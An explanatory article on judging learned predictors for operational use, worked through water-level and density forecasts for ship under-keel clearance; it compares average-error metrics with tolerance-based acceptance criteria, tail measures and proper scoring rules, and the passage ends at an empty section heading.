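# Judging whether a learned predictor is fit for operational use: error tolerances and average accuracy

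## Predictors, errors and the decision to put a model into service

A learned predictor is a computer program that estimates a quantity using a rule derived from past examples, whereas older methods use equations written by people. The quantity might be the height of a river tomorrow, a patient's blood glucose in half an hour or the load on a machine part. Every such program is sometimes wrong, so before people rely on one, somebody has to decide whether its errors are small enough, and its large errors rare enough, for the work that depends on it. The evidence is usually an average error over many test cases, which can be low even when the predictor fails in the cases where accuracy matters most.

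### A ship, a forecast and one foot of water

The pilot of a loaded ship bound for Houston, a local mariner who boards to guide it up the channel, has to know whether the keel will clear the bottom. Parker and Huff (1998), in *Modern Under-Keel Clearance Management*, define the clearance as the total depth of water minus the ship's dynamic draft, which is how deep the hull reaches while the ship is moving. The total depth is the charted depth, which hardly changes from day to day, plus the water level, which can change within hours. Tide tables cover only the astronomical part of the water level. They leave out the effects of wind, air pressure and river flow, and in parts of the Gulf of Mexico wind often affects the water level more than the tide does.

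The Houston Pilots' *Navigation Safety Guidelines for the Houston Ship Channel* (2026) allow a draft of 45 feet in the lower channel at zero tide, and less when weather or tide lowers the water, so that one foot (about 30 cm) stays under the keel. If a ship loads to that limit based on a water-level forecast that turns out 40 cm too high, it loses the whole margin and needs roughly 10 cm more water than the channel has. The forecast could make this error and still have excellent average accuracy for the year, if it missed by only two or three centimetres on every other day.

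In practice, Houston's pilots go by tide gauges, so a bad forecast may delay a ship rather than damage its hull. But gauge readings are of little use more than a couple of hours ahead, as Parker and Huff point out, and the shipper has to decide how much cargo to load well before that. Moran Shipping's *Port Update* (2024), a ship agent's bulletin, relayed the pilots' reminder that cold fronts push the water below zero tide and reduce the permitted draft. It suggested a cushion of one to two feet and recommended a National Weather Service model for predicting a front's effect.

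Keeping a large clearance under the keel all year round would limit how much cargo ships can carry. At Long Beach in California, according to NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, each extra foot of draft lets ships bring in 40,000 more barrels of crude oil. If the minimum clearance is too large, ships sail partly empty, move cargo into smaller vessels offshore, or wait hours for higher water. Too small a minimum leads to groundings and possibly a spill. Forecasts help ports choose a clearance between these extremes, and NOAA's *Coastal and Great Lakes Conditions Forecast* offers water levels up to 48 hours ahead, along with a separate product to help pilots in the channels. How far anyone can rely on such a forecast depends on how many centimetres it can be wrong by, and how often.

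### Errors, reference values and test data

Bowles, Tissot and colleagues (2005), in *Artificial Neural Network Predictions of Water Levels in a Gulf of Mexico Shallow Embayment*, describe a learned predictor built for this sort of user. It forecasts the water level at Rockport, Texas, mainly for ship captains. Its inputs are recent water levels, tide forecasts, wind speed and direction, wind forecasts and air pressure. It is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers. The numbers start out random, and training changes them little by little until the formula's output is close to the levels that gauges recorded.

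The gauge reading here is the reference value, the measurement that a prediction has to match. Reference values have an uncertainty of their own, which matters more for some quantities than for others. The error, or residual, is the predicted value minus the reference value for one case:

$$e_i = p_i - r_i$$

A forecast of 50 cm against a gauge reading of 10 cm has an error of +40 cm. The sign matters because a forecast that is too high can lead a ship to run aground, while one that is too low can lead its mast to hit a bridge. The Benefits of Ocean Observing Catalog's *National Water Level Observation Network (NWLON)* describes how pilots' dispatchers in Charleston add a foot to a ship's reported height whenever recent tides have run above the levels assumed in their bridge-clearance table.

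A flexible enough formula can reproduce its training examples almost exactly and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some cases back as test data. Bowles and colleagues had five years of hourly records. They trained a separate predictor on each year and tested it on each of the other four, which gave twenty tests.

The test data must be kept separate from the training data. Leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the training data, makes test errors too small. A developer could easily cause it by accident with hourly water levels. If the hours were split at random, the network might train on three o'clock and five o'clock and be tested on four o'clock, when the level had barely changed. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that random splits can overstate performance in this way wherever neighbouring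 measurements resemble each other. Keeping whole years apart, as at Rockport, mostly avoids the problem.

### Three averages from the same five errors

Developers usually rank models by a headline metric, which is a single average over all test cases. For predictions of a number, the common ones are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the coefficient of determination (R²). Five invented forecasts of levels, in centimetres above zero tide, show how each works.

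| Day | Forecast | Gauge | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 30 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | 56 | 60 | −4 | 16 |
| 3 | 41 | 40 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 57 | 60 | −3 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | −40 | +40 | 1,600 |

The MAE drops the signs and takes the plain average:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i| = \frac{2+4+1+3+40}{5} = 10 \text{ cm}$$

No day had an error anywhere near 10 cm. Four days were much better than that and one was much worse.

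The RMSE squares the errors first, averages them, and takes the square root at the end to get back to centimetres:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1630}{5}} \approx 18 \text{ cm}$$

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so day 5 now accounts for nearly all of the figure. Liu and colleagues recommend the RMSE where large misses are dangerous, and the MAE where they are rare oddities that should not dominate the result. That is sensible, but an RMSE of 18 cm could also come from five errors of 18 cm each, and a pilot would want to know whether the errors were equal or one was much larger than the rest.

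R² compares the squared errors with those of a very lazy predictor, one that gives the average gauge reading every time. That average is 30 cm here, written r̄ in the formula, and the readings differ from it by 0, 30, 10, 30 and −70 cm:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_i - p_i)^2}{\sum (r_i - \bar r)^2} = 1 - \frac{1630}{6800} \approx 0.76$$

A value of 1 would mean no error, and 0 would mean no improvement on the lazy predictor. R² has no units, so it is useful for comparing different problems but awkward for judging any one of them. In a harbour where the water swings three times as far around its average, the same five errors would give a denominator of 61,200 and an R² of 0.97, but the ship on day 5 would be in the same trouble. The sudden drop on day 5, which the forecast missed, provides 4,900 of the 6,800 in the original denominator and so, somewhat perversely, makes the score look better.

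The main metric reported for yes-or-no predictors is usually the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But users have to act at one score threshold, where the predictor misses some real cases and raises some false alarms. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it does not show whether either error rate at that threshold is acceptable.

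### What an acceptance criterion contains

An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, for deciding which results allow a predictor into service. *NOS Standards for Evaluating Operational Nowcast and Forecast Hydrodynamic Model Systems* (Hess, Gross and colleagues, 2003) provides an unusually complete one for the coastal case. It was written for the National Ocean Service (NOS), the part of NOAA responsible for nautical charts and tide predictions. It applies to statistical prediction schemes as well as to models based on the physics of moving water, so it covers neural networks too. NOAA (2025) still lists meeting NOS standards for model performance among the requirements for its forecast systems.

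Any such rule has to name a specific quantity, and "water level" is too broad. Hess and colleagues treat the level through the day, the height of high water and the time of high water as separate quantities to test, because a captain choosing an arrival time needs the time of high water, and a captain worried about clearance under the keel needs the other two.

The tolerance is the largest error acceptable for the intended use, in the units of the quantity being predicted. For coastal water levels it is 15 cm, an estimate of what pilots need for under-keel clearance. The standard describes its requirements as "user based" and says that the capabilities of the models do not influence them. Someone had to find out what ships need to set the 15 cm, because no amount of test data could have produced it.

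Hardly any predictor keeps every error within a tolerance, so the rule also needs an allowed share, which is the maximum fraction of predictions whose error may exceed the tolerance. A predictor could meet this limit even if the errors outside the tolerance were enormous, all in the dangerous direction, or in one unbroken run during the worst week of the winter. To prevent this, a gross-error limit sets a second, wider bound that almost no error may exceed, other limits count high and low errors separately, and a duration limit caps how long the predictor may stay badly wrong at a stretch.

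The rule should also specify how many cases the test uses, what period they come from and under what conditions the model is run. Hess and colleagues ask ideally for 365 days, to cover all the seasons, and for runs in working conditions, when some of the incoming measurements will be missing. Good results on clean historical records alone are not enough to show that a model will work in service.

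The rule also specifies a baseline, the simple or existing method that the new model must beat. Tidal water levels have two baselines, the tide table and the tide table shifted by its error a short time earlier, which is called persistence. Persistence is easy to compute and often hard to beat, so it is a much fairer comparison than no forecast.

Last, someone must have the authority to decide. At the NOS, a Technical Review Team has the final say on targets and acceptance. It can grant a waiver to a model that meets most of the targets, for instance if the model narrowly missed one or if no long enough record exists. It may also change the accuracy requirements to reflect what current models can do. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the requirements come from users alone, since a ship needs the same depth of water whether or not the best available model can forecast it. Some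 discretion is probably unavoidable, because without it the team would have to reject a useful forecast over a trivial shortfall, but it means that the published numbers don't fully determine which models go into service.

### Ranking models and accepting one

Suppose a second forecaster covers the same five days and misses by 14 cm every time, high on some days and low on others. Its MAE is 14 cm, worse than the first one's 10 cm, but its RMSE is also 14 cm, better than the first one's 18 cm, and its R² is 0.86, better than the first one's 0.76. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the metric the developer chooses. Liu and colleagues regard such disagreement as normal, since each metric penalises errors differently, and they advise choosing the one that best reflects the consequences of errors in the intended use.

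This is good advice, but it only produces a better ranking. The second forecaster stayed within the 15 cm tolerance on all five days, while the first exceeded it once, by a wide margin. (Five days would be far too few to accept either.) Ranking models requires only the models and the data, but accepting one also requires knowing how much error its use can tolerate. It may well be that none of the candidates is good enough, and a ranking can't show this.

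Comparing a model with a baseline such as the tide table only ranks it against one or two other methods, though beating the baseline is easily mistaken for being fit for use. Hess and colleagues treat improvement on other methods as a separate requirement, alongside targets for the size, share and duration of errors, and say that a model that fails it should not go into service. A forecast can beat a poor tide table and still be too inaccurate to use when loading a ship. If the tide table already meets every target, as it may in a sheltered harbour, there is little reason to install a model that merely meets them too.

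The decision is harder when a model clearly beats the existing method but still misses the targets. Rejecting it leaves pilots with the tide table, which is worse, and that is a decent argument for releasing the forecast anyway. There is also a decent argument against release, because a captain who knows the tide table is unreliable leaves a wide margin and might leave a narrower one for an official forecast that looks precise. The right choice depends on how people behave once they have the forecast, which no error statistic measures. Under the NOS rules, the review team can compromise by approving a forecast for only some of the hours ahead or only some of the locations.

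## Average error, the share outside tolerance and the size of the worst errors

An average error limits how often a predictor can be badly wrong, but the limit is much looser than most people expect. An RMSE of 9 cm means that errors of 30 cm almost never happen only under certain assumptions about how the errors are distributed, and those assumptions can be badly wrong for a learned predictor.

### The most large errors an average allows

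Take a water-level forecast with an RMSE of 9 cm, and the 15 cm tolerance from the NOS standard. Suppose that a share *s* of its errors are 15 cm or larger. Each of these adds at least 15² = 225 to the sum of squared errors, so the average squared error is at least 225*s*, even if every other forecast is perfect. But the average squared error is 9² = 81, so *s* can't be more than 81/225, or 36%. The same argument works for any tolerance *t*:

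$$\text{share of errors of size } t \text{ or more} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\text{RMSE}}{t}\right)^2$$

This is a form of Chebyshev's inequality. At 30 cm it gives a limit of 9%. Markov's inequality is the equivalent for plain averages and gives a limit of MAE/*t*, so with an MAE of 7.2 cm, up to 48% of errors could be 15 cm or more.

These limits are the tightest possible without further information. A forecast that is perfect 64% of the time and wrong by exactly 15 cm the rest of the time has an RMSE of 9 cm. Over a year of hourly forecasts (8,760 of them), an RMSE of 9 cm could come from 788 errors of 30 cm, or from a single error of 8.4 metres, if all the other forecasts are perfect.

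If the errors are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), far fewer of them are large than the Chebyshev limits allow. The curve's width, its standard deviation (SD), equals the RMSE when the errors average zero. With an SD of 9 cm, 9.6% of errors exceed 15 cm and only 0.09% exceed 30 cm, which is about 8 hours a year instead of 788. A weaker assumption is that the errors have a single peak and become steadily rarer on either side of it. This multiplies the Chebyshev limits by 4/9, giving 16% and 4%. The 4% limit is still more than forty times the Gaussian figure.

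There is no general reason to expect a predictor's errors to follow a bell curve. Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, illustrate this by approximating the curve (1 + *x*)² with the line 1 + 2.75*x*, for values of *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The errors run from −0.25 to +0.14 and bunch together at the upper end. The example has no random noise, so the errors come entirely from the line's failure to match the curve. A water-level predictor's errors could arise in much the same way if it does well in ordinary weather but doesn't capture the effect of a cold front.

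### Two predictors with the same RMSE

Two invented predictors show how much an average can hide. Predictor A has Gaussian errors with an SD of 9 cm. Predictor B is usually much better, with 97.1% of its errors Gaussian and an SD of only 3 cm, but the other 2.9% of its forecasts are 50 cm too low. B's RMSE is

$$\sqrt{0.971 \times 3^2 + 0.029 \times 50^2} = \sqrt{8.7 + 72.5} \approx 9.0 \text{ cm}$$

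which is the same as A's. For the MAE, the average size of a Gaussian error is about 0.8 times its SD, so A's is 7.2 cm and B's is

$$0.971 \times 0.8 \times 3 + 0.029 \times 50 \approx 2.3 + 1.5 = 3.8 \text{ cm}$$

The table also gives some percentiles of error size and the share of errors within each of two tolerances. The 95th percentile is the size below which 95% of errors fall.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
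|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 9.0 cm | 9.0 cm |
| MAE | 7.2 cm | 3.8 cm |
| Median error size | 6.1 cm | 2.1 cm |
| Share within 15 cm | 90.4% | 97.1% |
| 95th percentile of error size | 17.6 cm | 6.9 cm |
| 99th percentile of error size | 23.2 cm | 50 cm |
| Share beyond 30 cm | 0.09% | 2.9% |

A and B have the same RMSE, and B does better on the next four rows. But B is off by half a metre for about 254 hours a year, whereas A would make an error that large about once in 4,000 years of hourly forecasts. If an acceptance criterion required only that 95% of errors be within 15 cm, B would pass and A would fail.

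So a single tolerance can mislead in the same way as an average. B would fail if we added a gross-error limit, for example that no more than 1% of errors may exceed 30 cm. Neither predictor would then pass, which seems right, since A is slightly out too often and B is occasionally very wrong. The gross-error limit has to be low enough, because B would pass one set at 60 cm. Limits on direction and duration would still be needed, since the table would be identical if B's large errors were +50 cm or all fell in one storm.

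Percentiles help only if they are high enough to include the large errors. B's failures make up less than 5% of cases, so their size has no effect on its 95th percentile, which would still be 6.9 cm even if each failure were off by 5 metres. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) similarly criticises the median and the 90th percentile of percentage errors for responding too little to extreme errors. By contrast, *Be aware of error measures*, a paper on predicting the properties of molecules, proposes leaving out the largest 5% of errors before computing the MAE, so that rare large errors don't obscure the quality of the other predictions. That may be reasonable when a chemist wants to know how well a method works in general and suspects that a few laboratory values are wrong, but it would remove all of B's 50 cm errors and leave it with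 an MAE of 2.3 cm against A's 6.5 cm.

Chemists have found a learned model that behaves rather like B. *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (Pernot, Huang and Savin, 2020) compared several ways of estimating the energy that holds a molecule's atoms together. One was a model trained on 1,000 molecules, and another was MP2, an established approximation based on quantum physics. The reference values came from a more accurate calculation for 6,211 other molecules. Errors are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), a unit of chemical energy.

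| | Learned model | MP2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Share within 1 kcal/mol | 65% | 46% |
| RMSE | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| 95th percentile of error size | 4.7 | 3.35 |

The learned model has a very slightly lower MAE than MP2 and a much larger share of errors within 1 kcal/mol. However, it makes more large errors, especially for some molecules with several double bonds or rings. Errors above about 8 kcal/mol were more common with the learned model than with a much cruder physical method whose MAE is nearly twice as high. Pernot and colleagues conclude that, computing time aside, the choice between the learned model and MP2 depends on whether the user can accept a small percentage of large errors.

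### R² and the spread of the target

R² is even further from what a pilot needs, because it depends on how far the water swings, as the five-day example showed. It can be written in terms of the RMSE as

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{SD of the reference values}}\right)^2$$

An RMSE of 9 cm gives an R² of 0.98 in a harbour where the water level has an SD of 60 cm, but only 0.64 where the SD is 15 cm. Where large tides raise the SD to two metres, an R² of 0.98 corresponds to an RMSE of 28 cm.

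Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015), in *Beware of R2*, demonstrate the effect with a set of predictions whose R² is 0.49. When they add cases with the same errors but a wider range of true values, R² rises to 0.79, though the predictions are no more useful. This matters when people use R² to decide what to accept. A widely used set of criteria for models of molecular properties, which the paper discusses, requires a form of R² above 0.6 on test data. If a port applied a similar rule, a forecast with an RMSE of 9 cm would pass where the water level's SD was 15 cm and fail where it was 14 cm.

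R² can also mislead because some authors use the name for the square of the correlation between predictions and reference values, which ignores any constant error. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a made-up example in which every prediction is 15 units too high. The correlation with the true values is 1.00, but R² as defined above is −5.1, so the predictor does far worse than always predicting the average.

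R² remains popular partly because it seems to have a built-in scale. *Be aware of error measures* acknowledges this appeal, noting that there is no well-defined threshold for a good MAE, but criticises R² because it depends on the range of the test data. A tolerance provides such a threshold. Someone who knows that pilots need predictions accurate to within 15 cm can judge an error in centimetres directly and has little need for R².

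### Spotting large errors in published figures

Many papers report the RMSE and MAE but not the share of errors outside tolerance. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is then a useful clue to large errors. It is 1 if all errors are the same size and about 1.25 if they are Gaussian, and it grows when a few errors are much larger than the rest. It is 1.25 for predictor A and 2.4 for predictor B. In the chemistry comparison, it is 1.27 for MP2 and 1.94 for the learned model, so a reader could have suspected the learned model's large errors from the RMSE and MAE alone.

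Yagyu, Nagata and Nakajima (2026), in *Residual diagnostics for detecting the breakdown of the single power-law approximation*, use this ratio to check automatic curve fits to measurements of electrons that light knocks out of a surface. They divide the ratio by 1.25, so that it is 1 for Gaussian errors and 1.13 for Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. Based on test measurements of gold, they treat values above 1.7 as a sign of isolated spikes in the data. Predictor B would score 1.9 on their scale.

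The ratio of RMSE to MAE doesn't depend on the overall size of the errors or on their order. A forecast with Gaussian errors and an SD of two metres would still have an acceptable ratio of 1.25. For one of the silicon samples that Yagyu and colleagues measured, the fitted curve drifted smoothly above and below the data. This raised the RMSE and the MAE together, so the ratio stayed at 1.34, lower than for gold. They detected the problem only with a separate statistic that compares each error with its neighbour. The ratio can also be high for a harmless reason, for example if errors are Gaussian in both calm and windy weather but a bit larger when it is windy.

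If the individual errors are available, it is better to plot the share of predictions within tolerance for every possible tolerance. Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, proposed this as a standard way to compare predictors. The curve starts at zero tolerance and rises to 100% at the largest error in the test. A predictor whose curve is above another's everywhere is the better choice at any tolerance. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the tolerance. Bi and Bennett describe this as a choice between a predictor that fits almost everything loosely and one that fits tightly but has "catastrophic failures on a few points".

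The curves for predictors A and B cross at about 20 cm. B's climbs steeply to 97.1% by about 10 cm and then stays flat until 50 cm, while A's climbs more slowly before overtaking it. On a plot, B's 50 cm errors show up only as a thin gap below the top edge, which is easy to overlook. The curves for the learned chemistry model and MP2 also cross, at around 3 kcal/mol.

The area above the curve equals the MAE. The five forecasts in the previous section, with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 cm in size, show why. All five errors exceed any tolerance below 1 cm, four exceed a tolerance between 1 and 2 cm, and so on, until only the largest is left between 4 and 40 cm:

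$$1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 36 = 10 \text{ cm}$$

The MAE is the share of errors outside tolerance, added up over every possible tolerance. It gives all tolerances equal weight, including those that no user cares about.

Equal weighting makes more sense when nobody knows the right tolerance. *Echofilter* (2022) describes a learned model that draws boundary lines on sonar records from tidal streams so that analysts can exclude bad data. Its developers guessed that errors below 0.5 to 1 metre wouldn't affect later analysis, but expected this limit to vary between applications, so they judged the model by the whole curve. That is reasonable during development, but someone would still have to choose a point on the curve before accepting the model for a particular use.

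### Objections to counting errors outside a line

The most obvious objection to a tolerance is that its cutoff is arbitrary. With a tolerance of 15 cm, an error of 15.1 cm counts the same as one of 80 cm, while a forecast that was wrong by 14.9 cm every hour of the year would have a perfect record. Further limits, such as the gross-error limit, reduce the problem, but each has an arbitrary cutoff too.

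Counting also requires larger tests, because it records only whether each error exceeds the tolerance, not its size. If errors are Gaussian and average zero, an evaluator can estimate their SD and calculate the share beyond 15 cm from that. Counting the errors beyond 15 cm takes about 1.6 times as many test cases as this calculation to reach the same precision. For errors beyond 30 cm, counting takes about 16 times as many.

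Developers may also be tempted to tune a model to the tolerance. Suppose a cold front has a 30% chance of arriving before a ship does. If the front arrives first, the water will be at zero tide, and otherwise it will be 60 cm higher. A forecast of 60 cm is right 70% of the time and otherwise 60 cm too high, which could put a ship aground. A forecast of 42 cm, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, has a lower RMSE (27 cm against 33 cm) but is outside the tolerance every time. A developer who wants to maximise the share of forecasts within 15 cm will therefore train the model to forecast 60 cm. Once an error is certain to be outside the tolerance, making it larger doesn't lower that share.

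Pernot and colleagues retrained their model with 350 extra molecules, chosen either at random or because the original model had done worst on them. The random molecules gave a higher share of errors within 1 kcal/mol, 74% against 71%, but also a higher 95th percentile error, 3.15 kcal/mol against 2.49. (The comparison may overstate the benefit of the difficult molecules, since those added to the training set were presumably removed from the test set.) Someone tuning for the share within 1 kcal/mol would have picked the random molecules and accepted more large errors.

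These are good objections, but in some uses the harm does begin at a threshold. A ship with one foot (about 30.5 cm) of water to spare floats if the water-level forecast is 29 cm too high and touches the bottom if it is 32 cm too high. The threshold differs from ship to ship, so the total harm across a port probably rises more smoothly, but a limit for the port still has to be a number.

Counting the errors outside tolerance discards information about their size, but estimating that share from RMSE saves test cases only if the errors are Gaussian. An evaluator who applied the Gaussian formula to predictor B's RMSE would estimate that 0.09% of its errors exceed 30 cm, when the true figure is 2.9%. Counting needs more test cases, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It is also less sensitive to a single bad reading. If a faulty gauge gave one reading that was ten metres out,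 predictor A's RMSE for the year would rise from 9 to 14 cm, while the share outside tolerance would change by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

A developer can tune a predictor to any published measure, not only to a tolerance. A forecast of 42 cm gives the best RMSE, even though the water will not be at that level whether or not the front arrives. A forecast of 60 cm scores best on both the MAE and the tolerance. It is therefore safer to set several limits that are hard to satisfy all at once.

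Pernot and Savin considered accepting only methods whose largest error stayed within the tolerance, but concluded that this would rule out nearly every method in their field. They recommend publishing the share of errors within a tolerance alongside a high percentile of error size, so that users can start from either the error they can accept or the risk they are willing to take.

### Taguchi's continuous loss

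The best-known alternative to counting comes from manufacturing. Factories traditionally accepted any part within its specification and rejected any part outside it, which quality engineers call the goalpost model. The Japanese statistician Genichi Taguchi argued that a product loses value gradually as it departs from its target, and proposed a cost that rises with the square of the deviation:

$$L(e) = k\,e^2$$

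The constant *k* can be calculated from the known cost of one size of error. If a forecast error of 15 cm costs a port 900 dollars on average, then *k* is 900/15² = 4 dollars per square centimetre. An error of 14.9 cm costs 888 dollars and one of 15.1 cm costs 912 dollars, so the cost rises smoothly through the 15 cm tolerance. An error of 50 cm costs 10,000 dollars.

The standard illustration is a story about Sony televisions. According to Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, Sony's American teams aimed to get each set within specification, while its Japanese teams aimed for the target itself. Sets that were within specification but near the limits tended to disappoint customers. The account is secondhand, but the effect is plausible, since a set with several parts near their limits can easily be worse than you would expect from any one part. *Manufacturing conformity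 assessment through Taguchi's quality loss function* (1998) compares the quadratic cost with the goalpost one and finds it more consistent with modern definitions of quality.

For accepting predictors, though, Taguchi's loss has a serious weakness. The average of *k*e² is *k* times the squared RMSE, so a limit on the average loss is equivalent to a limit on the RMSE, expressed in dollars. Predictors A and B have the same expected cost, about 324 dollars per forecast, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

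Whether A and B are equally costly depends on whether cost grows with the square of the error. Squaring makes a 50 cm error about 11 times as costly as a 15 cm error. That ratio may be too high if the larger error only delays a ship, and it is far too low if the error tears open a tanker. *Understanding the Taguchi Loss Function* (Levinson, 2024) warns practitioners never to take any model for granted. The warning also applies to the goalpost model, a cost function that assigns zero cost to errors within tolerance and a fixed cost to those outside it.

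A compromise is to ignore errors within the tolerance and count only the excess beyond it. With a 15 cm tolerance, an error of 20 cm counts as 5 cm and one of 50 cm counts as 35 cm. Some learning methods train models this way, and it was the starting point for Bi and Bennett's curve. Averaged over all forecasts, the excess is 0.36 cm for predictor A and 1.0 cm for predictor B, so A does much better on this measure, although more of its forecasts are outside the tolerance. An evaluator with good figures for the costs of errors of different sizes could choose a curve that fits them, but such figures are often harder to obtain than a tolerance.

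### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average size of the largest errors, taken as a fixed fraction such as the top 5%. The measure comes from finance, where it describes the average loss on the worst days.

Expected shortfall, the average of the largest errors, is 21 cm for predictor A and 32 cm for predictor B when taken over the largest 5% of errors. Over the largest 1%, it is 26 cm for A and 50 cm for B. Unlike a percentile, it depends on how large the errors beyond the cut-off are, so doubling the size of B's failures would nearly double its expected shortfall. A limit on expected shortfall can also replace a limit on the share of errors outside tolerance, because if the largest 5% of errors average less than 15 cm, no more than 5% of errors can exceed 15 cm.

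The result depends heavily on the fraction of errors averaged. For the largest 20% of errors, A's expected shortfall is 16 cm and B's is 12 cm, because B's failures are averaged with many small errors. Somebody has to choose the fraction, as with a tolerance, but the fraction is harder to relate to a ship. A pilot can say how many centimetres of error would cause trouble but is unlikely to have a view on whether to average over the worst 1% or the worst 5%.

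Expected shortfall is also difficult to estimate. In a test with 500 cases, the worst 1% is five errors, and a single faulty reading could change their average drastically. A faulty reading has less effect on a gross-error limit, because it adds at most one to the count, however large the error. Neither measure can reveal failures that don't occur during the test. A test of 100 independent cases has about a 5% chance of including none of predictor B's 50 cm errors, and predictor B would then do extremely well on every measure described so far.

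### Probabilistic forecasts and proper scoring rules

The dilemma over the cold front arises because the forecaster can't express what they know in a single number. "70% chance of 60 cm, 30% chance of zero" is a better forecast than either 60 cm or 42 cm. Judging such forecasts takes a scoring rule, which compares the stated probabilities with what happened. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

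The simplest is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes that there is a 30% chance of the front arriving and says so, the expected score is

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.3)^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$$

If a forecaster believes the risk is 30%, saying so gives an expected squared error of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 from saying 0% or the 0.25 from saying 50%. Without the squaring, the expected error would be 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so the forecaster would do best to say 0%.

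The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. For quantities such as water levels, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for whether the water exceeds each possible level. If the forecast is a single number, this score equals the absolute error.

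Unlike the AUC, these scores depend on the probabilities themselves and not only on their order. Baygin and colleagues built three sets of probabilities that ranked cases in the same order and so had the same AUC, 0.825. One set was about right, one was too cautious and one was overconfident, and a proper score distinguishes them.

Proper scores are still averages, so rare events may hardly affect them. Suppose predictor B's developer assumes Gaussian errors with an SD of 9 cm and so always states a 0.09% chance of an error beyond 30 cm, when the true rate is 2.9%. The expected Brier score is 0.0289, against 0.0282 for a developer who states the true rate, a difference of less than 3%. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts much better, at 0.20 against 0.13. But its penalty when an event given zero probability occurs is so large that one such event can outweigh years of good forecasts.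 A good score by either rule also doesn't mean that the forecast is accurate enough to use, because a forecaster can correctly state how likely large errors are and still make them.

Checking the stated probabilities against a tolerance is therefore worthwhile as well. *Uncertainty-Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material-Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (Afifi, Khabou and colleagues, 2026) does both for a model that predicts how a used angle grinder will behave if it is put back into service. The model gives a Gaussian distribution for each of nine quantities, such as temperatures and motor current. On average, 96.5% of its predictions were within 2% of the measured value. For motor current, the model's predicted probability of crossing a limit was close to the observed frequency. Because the 96.5% is an average over the nine quantities, one of them could be within tolerance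 only 69% of the time if the others always were.

Reliable probabilities are more useful in practice than a fixed tolerance because each user can apply their own tolerance. The captain of a fully loaded tanker could look up the chance that the water will be 15 cm lower than forecast, while the captain of a half-empty ship could look up the chance that it will be 60 cm lower. Each captain would still have to decide how small that chance must be for them to sail.

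## How a tolerance is derived from the use of the prediction

The 15 cm tolerance for coastal water levels came from an estimate of what pilots need. Other tolerances come from longer calculations, which may start from physics, the uncertainty of an instrument, natural variation in the human body, the consequences of a wrong decision or the accuracy of existing methods. The starting point greatly affects the tolerance. NOAA has used two limits for harbour water temperature, one about two and a half times the other, and the origin of only one is clear.

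### From a ship's draft to a limit on temperature

Forecasts of the water's temperature and salinity matter to pilots indirectly, because both affect its density. A ship sinks until it has displaced its own weight of water, so it sits deeper in warm or fresh water than in cold salt water. Hess and colleagues learned that pilots wanted to know a ship's draft to the nearest 7.5 cm (3 inches), and worked backwards to find how wrong the temperature and salinity forecasts could be.

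For a ship with straight sides, the weight it can carry per square metre of hull is proportional to the density of the water, ρ, times the draft, *D*. If the density turns out lower than forecast by a small amount ρ′, the draft has to grow by *D*′ to make up for it, and the two changes are nearly equal as fractions. The limit on the density error is therefore

$$\frac{|\rho'|}{\rho} < \frac{D'}{D} = \frac{0.075}{15.25} \approx 0.5\%$$

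The draft of 15.25 m (50 feet) was about the largest of any ship at the time. Half a percent of the density of water is about 5 kg per cubic metre.

This allowance can be divided between temperature and salinity in many ways, since a tighter limit on one allows a looser limit on the other. Hess and colleagues considered salinities from 0 to 30 (roughly, grams of salt per kilogram of water) and temperatures from 0 to 24 °C. For each combination, they looked for pairs of error limits that would keep the density within 0.5% even if both errors were at their worst together, and chose the pair with the largest product. They then took the smallest limit for each variable across all combinations, which was 3.5 for salinity and 7.7 °C for temperature.

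In warm, slightly salty water, an error of 3.5 in salinity changes the density by about 2.6 kg per cubic metre, and an error of 7.7 °C changes it by about 2.3 kg per cubic metre. Together, these changes nearly equal the allowed density error. Near freezing, temperature affects density much less, so the temperature limit could be far looser.

This kind of derivation is probably the best, because anyone who disagrees with the result can find the step they disagree with. But the result is only as reliable as the figure it starts from. If pilots had asked for the draft to within 5 cm, the limits would have been 2.0 for salinity and 5.4 °C for temperature, so a difference of one inch in the pilots' judgement changes the salinity limit by more than 40%.

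Deriving the tolerances separately also makes it easy to miss that the errors they allow reduce the same margin. A ship leaving Houston with 30 cm under its keel loses 15 cm if the water-level forecast is too high by the full tolerance and another 7.5 cm if the density forecast is wrong by the full tolerance, but it still floats. The gross-error limits in the NOS standard are twice the tolerances, and if both forecasts were wrong by that much, the ship would need about 45 cm to stay afloat.

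### How 7.7 °C became 3 °C

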